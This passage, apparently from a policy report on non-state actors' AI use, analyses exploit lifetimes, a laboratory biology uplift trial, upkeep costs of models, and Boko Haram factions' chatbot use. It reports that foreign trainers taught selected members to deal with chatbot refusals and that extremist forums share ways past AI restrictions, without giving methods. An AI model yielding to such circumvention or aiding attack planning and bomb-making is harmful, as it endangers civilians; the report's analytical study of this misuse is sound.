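| Exploits | Code that takes advantage of a flaw in software | A lot, for some kinds of software |
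| Tools | Programs for working inside a network after getting in | Much of the programming |
| Infrastructure | Servers for running operations, and practice networks for training and testing | Help with setting it up; the group must still obtain it and replace what it loses |
| Organisation | Planning, coordination and a way for the parts to learn from each other | Little |

Exploits get the most public attention, and AI's progress has been most visible there, as GLM-5.3's cheap Firefox exploits show. But if Smeets is right about what holds states back, cheaper exploits would remove only one of their problems, and probably not the largest.

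Smeets was writing about states, which often need to reach a particular target at a particular time undetected. A criminal gang can try a thousand companies and rob whichever one has weak security. The gang needs less of everything in the table, so AI might help it more than it would help a military command with the same staff.

Models can also perform long sequences of technical steps themselves, as the best closed models did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an undefended network. Users don't need the know-how for steps the model performs, but they still need it for laboratory work, which they have to do by hand.

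### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, can replace laboratory training comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

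The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and assessors didn't know who had used AI.

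The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI users did better on some other measures. In growing and maintaining cells, the first of the three central tasks, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the stage. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times,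 meaning that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The headline result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. When people must complete several hard tasks, help with one of them barely changes how many people complete them all. Suppose each of three tasks has a 40% chance of success. The chance of completing all three is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If AI raises the chance on one task to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 8%. In a group of 77, about six people would complete all three instead of five.

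Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial still makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and might welcome such a finding, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

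The participants' accounts help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model or other resource, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Using the models more heavily didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

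More than half of the people without AI managed cell culture using websites and videos, which counts against the stronger claims about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected it to be difficult without a teacher, because it depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye. A patient beginner with a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts can evidently learn some of the know-how that specialists usually get from a mentor.

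### Why written tests give a different answer

AI made a much larger difference on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Results from experts using the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

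A fourfold rise in accuracy doesn't show how good the novices became, because it could mean going from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%. But beating experts is a high standard. Almost nine in ten participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some participants must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A novice can therefore do very well on a written task by giving the model the question and copying its reply. The score then measures the model's knowledge more than any skill the novice has gained.

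In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the model's advice, and a small slip can ruin days of work. A novice may not know which of several mistakes caused a failure, or may describe it to the model so badly that the advice doesn't fit. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. The models in the trial also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials on the molecular cloning task.

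The two results are compatible, because AI could help a group a great deal if its main problem is finding and understanding information, but would help less if the group already has good instructions and can't carry them out. The laboratory result is more relevant for assessing the danger of a physical attack.

Even so, the trial left out much of what a real group would face. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, connect the tasks into one project or keep their work secret. Aum had so much trouble in these areas. In other ways the conditions were harder than real life. Participants worked four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. A determined group could avoid these limits and work for longer than eight weeks.

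Most participants also worked mainly with older models, released before August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The few earlier hands-on studies were either very small or short. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so their effect on physical work is unknown. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes in the cloning task. It's less clear how much they would help with handling cells, unless they can watch the user work and correct errors as they happen.

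The trial also tested only novices, who may not be the most worrying group. A sub-expert in Ouagrham-Gormley's sense, such as Aum's virologist, already has some laboratory habits and could judge many of a model's answers. He would lack experience in a neighbouring field, and a model might partly make up for that. The trial can't show how much, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

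## What loses its value, and what renewal costs

A group can achieve less with a model over time, because almost everything around the file of weights loses value. The file itself will hold the same numbers in ten years and, on a working machine, produce output of the same quality.

An account loses all its value when the provider closes it. Hardware lasts longer, but it breaks. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At that rate, a server with eight chips would have roughly one hardware fault a year. A group that used its server lightly might have fewer, but if sellers refused to deal with it, even one failed chip could be hard to replace.

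Trained people leave, get arrested or forget skills they don't practise. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data. This hardly matters for grammar or chemistry, but the model won't know about software that came out later. The group can give it recent documents to read, as long as somebody keeps finding them. Attacks on computers also depend on flaws that the software's developer may fix at any time. When defenders move to newer models, the group loses any lead it had over them.

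### A simple model of upkeep

Economists describe machinery that wears out with a stock model, which also works for a group's accounts, chips or trained staff:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + I

K(t) is the stock in month t, d is the share that the group loses each month, and I is what it adds. To keep the stock steady, the group has to replace exactly what it loses:

I = dK

The model is an illustration, since nobody has published reliable figures for how long such groups keep their accounts. Suppose a group has ten working accounts with a half-life of six months, meaning that half of them would be gone after six months without replacement. The monthly loss is then

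d = 1 − 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 0.109

and the group must replace about 1.1 accounts a month. If the provider gets better at spotting misuse and the half-life falls to two months, d rises to 0.293 and the group must replace about 2.9.

A group that did not replace lost accounts would have two or three left after a year in the slower case and probably none in the faster one. If it could add only one account a month, the total would settle at I/d, which is about nine accounts in the slower case and three or four in the faster one. Better detection would therefore shrink the operation but not end it.

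The weakest assumption is that losses come a few at a time. A provider that recognises one account might find the other nine through what they have in common and close them all at once. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026, every customer lost access to them at the same time, so spare accounts would not have helped.

The model also assumes that the group can always add to its stock. Often this depends on an outsider, or on the stock itself, as when experienced members train recruits. If the last person who can teach a skill leaves, I falls to zero at the same time as K.

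### The Stinger's batteries

Afghan insurgents depended on an outsider to renew one of their best weapons. In 1986 the CIA began supplying them with the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, for their war against the Soviet army. Pakistani officers trained the crews. According to Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars* (2004), the agency distributed about 2,300 Stingers and still could not account for about 600 in 1996.

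A stored missile needs little attention, but firing it requires a battery unit, which powers the weapon and cools its heat-seeking sensor. Each unit works once and has a limited shelf life. When American supplies stopped, the Afghan groups had no factory that could make new ones. Stingers left over from the 1980s are not known to have shot down any American aircraft in the 2001 campaign, and many specialists suspected that the batteries had expired.

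There are other possible explanations. The CIA had spent years buying missiles back, and American aircraft often flew too high for a Stinger to reach. Still, a missile without a working battery is unusable, even if the rest of it is in perfect condition.

An AI capability can fail in the same way, although different parts need replacing. A group can copy software and weights for free, so it spends its upkeep money on what it can't copy, such as chips, people and access. Governments would find AI harder to recover than the missiles the CIA offered to buy back, because someone who sells back a model's weights can keep a copy.

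### How far a frozen model falls behind

A group that downloads a model and never replaces it has a frozen model. Its ability stays the same while the best available models improve. As Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, the gap after t years is roughly

gap(t) = gap at download + 14t

According to the website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, the scale is arbitrary and only the distance between two models is meaningful. One test gives some idea of what a gap of about 21 points, or eighteen months at the trend rate, means in practice. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model eighteen months earlier.

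DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 139.7, 3 points behind the best closed model of the time. A group still using it in early August 2026 would have been almost 23 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. Switching to Kimi K3 would have cut the gap to about 5 points.

Switching to Kimi K3 would have required much more hardware, since even a compressed version needs at least eighteen large accelerators. With only eight, the group could have run Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, but would have recovered less than half of the lost ground.

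A group that replaces its model often keeps the gap with the frontier from growing indefinitely. Suppose the best open-weight model is always half a year, or 7 points, behind the frontier, and the group can always run it.

| How often the group replaces its model | Gap just after replacement | Gap just before the next one | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 7 points | 10.5 points | 8.8 points |
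| Every 12 months | 7 points | 21 points | 14 points |
| Never, over the first two years | 7 points at the start | 35 points at the end | 21 points |

Replacing the model four times a year instead of once keeps the group about 5 points closer to the frontier on average. That is a modest gain for a group that would have to rebuild its agent software each time, so yearly replacement might be sensible for many.

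For many uses, the gap with the frontier also overstates how much value an older model loses. A group competes with the people it is attacking, who may not have the newest model either. A small firm that uses no AI for its defence gains nothing from newer models unless its software suppliers use them to fix their products. The gap matters most where both sides use AI and the better model tends to win.

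### How long an exploit lasts

Exploits probably lose their value faster than anything else a group can own. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to cause harm is temporary. He argues that how long a cyberweapon stays effective depends partly on its technical features (the flaw, the means of reaching it and the harmful code itself) and partly on the attacker and the defender. He concludes that the temporary nature of cyberweapons benefits great powers and requires military cyber programmes to be funded differently.

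His argument concerns states, but it should apply even more strongly to smaller groups. A country with hundreds of specialists can develop new exploits while it uses the old ones, whereas a gang that bought a single exploit has nothing left when that exploit stops working, unless the gang has kept enough money to buy another.

The best measurements of exploit lifetimes are older and look less discouraging for attackers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix, using data from 2002 to 2016 supplied by a group of researchers it calls BUSBY. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years after initial discovery before the flaw became publicly known, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than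 nine and a half years.

If exploits expire at a constant rate, the average life gives a yearly value for d:

d = 1 − e^(−1/average life) = 1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

A group with ten such exploits would need to replace one or two a year. The constant rate is only an approximation, because early losses were somewhat faster. At that rate, a quarter of exploits would expire within two years, but in the data a quarter expired within a year and a half.

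Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, which implies a yearly loss of about 51%. This figure is probably more relevant to a criminal gang or armed group that can't find software flaws itself, and would have to replace about half its exploits every year. The study doesn't establish why bought exploits expired sooner, but a seller may have offered the same one to several customers, and each use is a chance for someone to notice it.

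Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often other people found the same flaw. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile in a typical year, below 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole fourteen years. They suggest that secret and public researchers may have looked for different kinds of flaw with different techniques. At these rates, they argue, an attacker might need only a few spare exploits.

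The long lifetimes are compatible with Smeets's argument. They measure how long a flaw stays publicly unknown, and an exploit can stay secret for years partly because its owner rarely uses it. A gang that attacks a thousand companies gives defenders at each one a chance to examine its methods.

Nor does an exploit become worthless when the flaw becomes public. Its useful life against a particular target is roughly

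useful life = time until defenders learn of the flaw + time until a fix exists + time until the target installs it

The first part can be zero for a group that attacks only careless targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services that companies had left exposed to the internet. These attackers need little upkeep because their targets are slow to fix such weaknesses.

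### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, so each one should stay secret for less time. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), software companies and researchers published 17,004 flaws in October 2026, four times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's narrower count of serious flaws from 21 major organisations reached about 2,500 in July, five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI warns that part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws.

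The low rate of rediscovery in the older data may no longer hold. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) describes PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The code had been there for more than a decade when a security firm found the flaws with an OpenAI model. Another team independently found them days later with a Google model. After so long, two discoveries within days of each other are unlikely to be a coincidence.

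*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer who had only a rough idea of what a flaw involved, but whose AI agents found it before the public fix. If this is typical, even a rumour about a secret flaw can make the secret lose its value. Developers often warn each other privately about a flaw while preparing a fix, and they now run a greater risk of alerting attackers when they do.

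Large companies already act as if software flaws now stay secret for less time. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, will cut the time it gives developers before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic, which says it is seeing more rediscovery, has moved from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Neither company gives a rate to compare with the 5.7%.

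As a rough illustration, suppose each flaw's risk of exposure has risen fourfold, in line with the number of published flaws. The average life would fall from 6.9 years to about 1.7, and the share lost each year would rise from 13.5% to 44%. The true change could be much smaller, because software may contain so many flaws that a fourfold increase in discoveries leaves most undiscovered. It could also be larger for flaws that current models find easily, since different models may keep finding the same ones.

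Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. The proportion fixed should rise, since some of the reports were recent, but volunteers maintain many of the projects. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro, expects shorter deadlines to burn these volunteers out.

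Organisations also take time to install fixes. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry survey in which the median time to finish installing fixes rose from 32 days to 43. It also reports that somebody tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the official fix.

AI appears to shorten the time an exploit stays secret, but exploits still remain useful long after disclosure, and that period may be getting longer. This hurts groups that hoard secret exploits for use against careful targets. It is much less of a problem for groups that attack whoever is slow to update. They may even benefit, because every published flaw gives them a new way to attack organisations that haven't fixed it.

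Upkeep also depends on the price of a replacement:

yearly cost of upkeep = d × number of exploits × price of each replacement

If d rises from 13.5% to 44%, total upkeep still falls as long as a new exploit costs less than about 31% of the old price. That looks achievable for some software. According to *Examine Your Assumptions*, an AI agent found 21 unknown flaws in the video software FFmpeg for about $1,000 in computing, or less than $50 each. An attacker must still turn a flaw into a working exploit, which took a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data. But GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest that models can now do some of that work cheaply too.

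Some evidence suggests that attackers have increased their use of unknown flaws, though by less than the surge in discoveries. The figures in *Examine Your Assumptions*, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), show an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August. These figures include only detected cases, so the real numbers are higher.

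A group that uses AI to replace its exploits needs a reasonably current model, since defenders will probably have used older ones to find and fix the easier flaws. A model that is never updated would fall behind the defenders' models and find fewer unpatched flaws.

### Who pays for the upkeep

With a hosted model, the provider pays for nearly all the technical upkeep, while the group pays for its subscription and replaces lost accounts. A fraudster therefore benefits from billions of dollars of investment for $20 a month, as long as the provider doesn't detect the fraud.

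A group that uses open-weight models can stay near the frontier by switching to each new public release, which the developer has paid to create. The group still pays to run the model, and it may need more hardware for each new release. It also has no influence over whether there will be another release.

A group that steals a model has to pay to maintain it, and its advantage doesn't last long. Epoch AI lists thirteen models that took the lead between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days. A stolen model would therefore stop being the best within about two months on average, though it could remain useful for much longer.

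The thief's advantage over people who wait for free models lasts somewhat longer. Suppose a gang had stolen the weights of GPT-5.3 Codex, which led the index with 156.2 points when it came out in February 2026. The gang would have been ahead of free models for about five months, until Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, a difference well within the margin of error. If the theft had cost $1 million, the most that RAND allows for a criminal syndicate's operation, each month of that lead would have cost about $200,000. A gang might consider this worthwhile if it had a valuable use ready, but it would be an expensive way to maintain a capability for years.

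A group that trains its own models must pay the full cost of development each time it renews them. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, staying there would cost between 8 and 43 times as much after three years.

In practice, then, upkeep pushes groups towards other people's models. This saves them money but makes them dependent.

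### Which uses need the most upkeep

How much a group must renew depends on what it uses the model for. The ranking below is a judgement, since nobody has measured the renewal costs of these uses side by side.

| Use | What keeps its value | What the group must renew | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time planning help | The advice it has already received | Nothing after the attack | Very low |
| Fraud | The model's ability to write and imitate | Accounts, details about new victims, ways to collect the money | Low for the model, moderate for the business |
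| Drone guidance | Software that recognises familiar objects in familiar terrain | Drones, parts, operators, and new footage when conditions change | Low to moderate for the software, high for the equipment |
| Intrusion campaigns against well-defended targets | General programming skill | Exploits, servers, access to networks, skilled staff and a current model | High for nearly everything |

Fraudsters need to do little to maintain their AI because a model that writes well today will still write well next year. They have to keep finding victims and replacing the accounts they use to reach them, but they had to do that before AI. An open-weight model that is never updated would serve most fraudsters for years.

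A recognition program that guides a drone can run on a small computer without a provider's permission, and it can stay accurate for a long time if the surroundings don't change. But the group loses drones, especially if it uses them as weapons, and replacements have to come through a supply chain that somebody could interrupt. The opponent can also change how its vehicles look or how it defends them, and then the group needs new footage and somebody who can retrain the program.

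Intrusion campaigns need the most upkeep because defenders try to make the attackers' tools useless. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A company that watches its network well may throw the attackers out, forcing them to find another way in. But a gang that robs whichever company is easiest to rob may need little more upkeep than a fraudster.

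### When one success is enough

The need to keep AI capabilities working offers little protection against a group that needs to succeed only once, when the attack is simple and takes a week to prepare.

The objection is weaker when success is difficult, because the group must then keep its capability through a long preparation or several failures. Suppose that a group needs a hosted model for each attempt, makes one attempt a month, and has a 10% chance each month of permanently losing access before it can try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the group has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once within a year, compared with 46% if its access were secure. If each attempt has a 50% chance, it has an 82% chance, compared with nearly 100%. The risk of losing access cuts the group's chance of success by more than two-fifths in the difficult case, but by less than a fifth in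 the easy one.

Some of the most ambitious plots have resembled the difficult case. Aum Shinrikyo ran a biological programme for years and made several failed attempts at an attack. A group like that would need money, a place to work and people who stay with it, even if the final attack took only an hour.

But the calculation assumes that the group can lose its model. A group with its own copy of an open-weight model keeps it through any number of failures, so only its machines and people need upkeep, and those were the harder things for Aum to manage.

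The model's advice also loses value faster in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw for all its customers with one update, but people remain vulnerable to the same poisons, so advice about physical harm may stay useful much longer than advice about a particular program. A model two years out of date would be a poor tool for breaking into a well-run company's computers, but it might be almost as useful as ever for planning a physical attack.

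## Armed groups: use, training and outside sponsors

Boko Haram's use of AI is better documented than any other armed group's, and it lasted at least about two years. In July 2026, Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published the full results of 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. She held the interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, but they mostly concern 2023 and 2024. Only one interviewee could describe the group's use of AI in 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

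"Boko Haram" now covers two rival organisations. Boko Haram's leader, Abubakar Shekau, pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in 2015, and the group became the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), according to UNIDIR's *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024). It split a year later, and Shekau's side returned to an older name, usually shortened to JAS. ISWAP still has the Islamic State's backing. JAS has a looser command, and its units can fund themselves through robbery and ransom, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, an article on the group's resurgence. Both factions adopted AI, although only ISWAP had a rich sponsor.

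### How the tools arrived

Foreigners taught ISWAP's commanders to use chatbots. Former members told Juelich that foreign operatives visited their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander described a workshop in 2023 or 2024 where the trainers, whom members called "the white guys", demonstrated the tools on a big screen. He said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) says only that the trainers were "likely" part of the Islamic State's network.

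The trainers also brought laptops, set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. Some of the teaching took place online, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Former members of JAS said they had received training too, through different jihadist contacts.

Trainers crossed borders to explain a product that anybody can start using in minutes. One reason is that commanders didn't know what the tools could do for them. Another is that the chatbots sometimes refused requests, so the trainers taught selected users how to deal with refusals. Visitors can also carry lessons from one affiliate to the others, which helps members of a network avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

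Juelich thinks AI know-how is spreading between armed groups through the same channels that have long spread weapons skills and drone knowledge. She adds that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates", since the Islamic State runs its provinces as a connected network. This is plausible, but all her interviewees came from Boko Haram, so she is inferring it from how the Islamic State usually operates.

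### The AI units

Both factions set up units to work with AI behind the front line. ASIS gives their size as 5 to 20 people, but a former JAS commander described one with 23 members that worked in a solar-powered room, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* ("Just ask Grok"), a Greek account of reporting by Al Jazeera. It also says the units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers.

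The factions probably made the tools more useful by choosing such people, since experts seem to get more from AI than novices do, as Hong and colleagues suggested. The factions' situation therefore differs from the one most studies of novices examine.

Fighters usually couldn't ask a chatbot themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted the model and sent back an answer. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that leaders limited access by rank and trust to keep oversight. This also means fewer people can expose the group through a careless question, but it causes delays because a few specialists have to handle everyone's problems.

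ISS's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes specialised units that both factions already had, including a police service whose agents collect intelligence in civilian communities. In terms of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the factions had made similar organisational changes before, so adding another specialist unit was probably not a great upheaval.

HSToday concludes that the units make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. That seems right if one member defects or dies, since the others can train a replacement. But a unit that gathers its trained people and laptops in one room could lose most of them in one raid.

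### Connections, devices and accounts

The interviewees described using the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The units therefore needed only laptops, electricity, an internet connection and working accounts. Laptops are easy to charge with solar panels, but a server running a large open-weight model would be much harder to power that way.

According to iAfrica's *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training*, Islamic State's central organisation supplied ISWAP with encrypted satellite links from about 2023, along with hardware and paid subscriptions. The links were probably its most valuable material contribution, because an internet connection is harder to get in a war zone than a laptop, and a group in the countryside of north-east Nigeria can't count on the mobile network.

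Subscriptions cost little by comparison. If all 20 members of a large unit paid $20 a month for each of the six services, the total would be $2,400 a month, or $28,800 a year. The actual total was probably much lower, because people can share accounts and several of the services have free versions. An organisation with thousands of fighters could afford even $28,800. Contacts outside Nigeria helped the units manage the accounts and payments, which suggests that making payments from where they were was harder than finding the money.

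The units also lost accounts. ADF Magazine and HSToday both report that when a provider suspended an account, or it became risky to use, the units moved to another. A group that uses several services is hard to shut out completely. If each provider has a 30% chance of having blocked all the group's accounts at any given moment, a group that relies on one provider has no access 30% of the time. If the six providers act independently, the chance that all of them have blocked the group at once is less than 0.1% (0.3^6). This calculation doesn't hold if providers tell each other whom they have banned, because one discovery could then close accounts everywhere.

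iAfrica draws a contrast with governments, which must go through budgets, procurement and legal review before they adopt a new model, while a commander needs a device, a connection and perhaps a subscription. This is a fair description of how quickly a group can switch from one chatbot to the next. It understates the first step. ISWAP needed foreign trainers, equipment from abroad and new units before it used AI regularly.

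*Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the study by saying the group had violated its policies, while Google and Anthropic pointed to protections built into their models. ASIS reports that AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since 2024. The study can't show whether they have, because it describes how the group dealt with older safeguards.

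### What the factions used AI for

Former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. Beforehand, they used it to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones and plan attacks. When some commanders asked their unit's specialist how to handle newly acquired guns, he told them to ask Grok. In one battle, a fighter wore a camera that sent pictures to base, where a commander uploaded them to ChatGPT and used its analysis to send new instructions. After failed attacks, members described their tactics to a chatbot and asked why these hadn't worked.

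About 10 of the 27 interviewees mentioned explosives. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. Juelich told Al Jazeera that she worried less about the information, much of which had been available for years in manuals and online, than about people being able to ask about a specific problem and come back when something went wrong. Such troubleshooting draws on the weak kind of tacit knowledge, which language models seem best able to supply.

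Mistakes with explosives had also killed many of the group's own people. In one accident, an unexploded bomb reportedly killed 40 people after members disagreed about what to do with it. Former members said the group later consulted AI about such munitions. If the advice was good, it could have saved experienced bomb-makers, whom a group cannot quickly replace.

In the best-known example, ISWAP members asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the Nigerian army digs around its bases, after seeing similar jumps in a film. Mechanics modified the motorcycles and fighters practised. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said that fighters could cross the trenches in the next attack.

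ISWAP got the idea from a film and advice from a chatbot, but supplied everything else itself, and lost more than two lives for every rider who succeeded. It could absorb those deaths because it had many fighters and its leaders were willing to accept the losses. A cell of five people with the same advice would not have survived. A group's size can therefore greatly affect whether it can turn a model's output into a physical effect, even when everybody has access to the same model.

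None of the reported uses involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them, but ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has managed to acquire any.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

Before the study, most evidence about jihadists' use of AI came from what they left online, such as forum posts and propaganda. GNET (2025), the website of a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and text. But according to the study's interviewees, ISWAP had by then been training commanders for about two years. Researchers who rely on propaganda will mostly find AI used to make it, because groups don't publish the questions they ask AI about captured guns.

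Several things make the interviews more credible. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she spoke to most people more than once (about twice on average), which gave her a chance to notice inconsistencies. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Members of two factions that fight each other gave similar accounts of training and special units, which is more convincing than agreement within one faction. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find.

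But the 57 interviews came from only 27 witnesses, and several of them may have attended the same workshop or heard the same stories. They were remembering events from one to three years earlier. People who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse, and a former fighter could exaggerate to seem important or play down his own part by crediting the AI. Because access was so restricted, some of what they said about AI may have been second-hand.

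The difference AI made is much harder to determine. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much the group's capabilities improved, and contains no claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. One former fighter said the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an operation, and that they learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. They might have learned this from the losses alone.

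The foreign trainers make it even harder to judge how much AI helped, because they belonged to networks that have shared weapons skills for years. Their visits could have improved a faction's bombs without AI, and an interviewee who saw better bombs after the training would have trouble separating the chatbot's contribution from the trainers'. A proper comparison would need records of attacks by similar units with and without AI, from a period when nothing else important changed, which the Lake Chad region is unlikely to provide.

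ASIS quotes a stronger claim from the study, that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, which no single improvement could have made possible. The testimony doesn't establish this, for the same reason. It supports the narrower conclusion that the factions probably organised regular use of AI with outside help, and that they thought it was worth the trouble. They kept paying for accounts and replacing lost ones, which is some evidence that AI was useful to them, although organisations also pay for things that turn out not to be useful.

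### Other armed groups

Evidence on other groups is thinner, and much of it concerns propaganda. ADF Magazine (2026) describes broadcasts in which AI-generated newsreaders discuss Islamic State operations. It also quotes Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, who said in 2025 that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities" rather than to revolutionise what they could do. Most of what Juelich's interviewees described would also fit that judgement, because Boko Haram was already making bombs and attacking bases long before it used chatbots.

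Some groups give their supporters advice about AI. Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI* reports that one Islamic State affiliate's publication has ranked models from American and Chinese companies and recommended more private services for sensitive questions. Dnews reports that Tech Against Terrorism got inside a technical forum where Islamic State supporters gave each other instructions on using AI and getting past its restrictions. Neither report shows how many people follow the advice, or whether any of them belong to an armed unit.

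Police cases provide better evidence about individuals and cells, because investigators can recover chatbot conversations from seized phones. The researchers Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Part of this rise would have happened even if AI gave plotters no advantage, because plotters, like other people, increasingly use chatbots for ordinary research, and investigators who expect to find such conversations are more likely to look for them.

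Drone use is easier to document than chatbot use because drones leave wreckage and victims. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has used modified commercial drones to drop explosives on soldiers and militias in Mali and Burkina Faso since about 2023. ISWAP previously used drones only for surveillance. ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows* describes the group's first direct attack with armed drones, in which it sent four carrying grenades towards a Nigerian base. A person can fly such drones without AI, so these attacks alone are weak evidence of AI use. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they had consulted chatbots about adapting commercial drones, but there is no comparable testimony from JNIM.

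| Group or network | Reported use | Evidence | Strength of the evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
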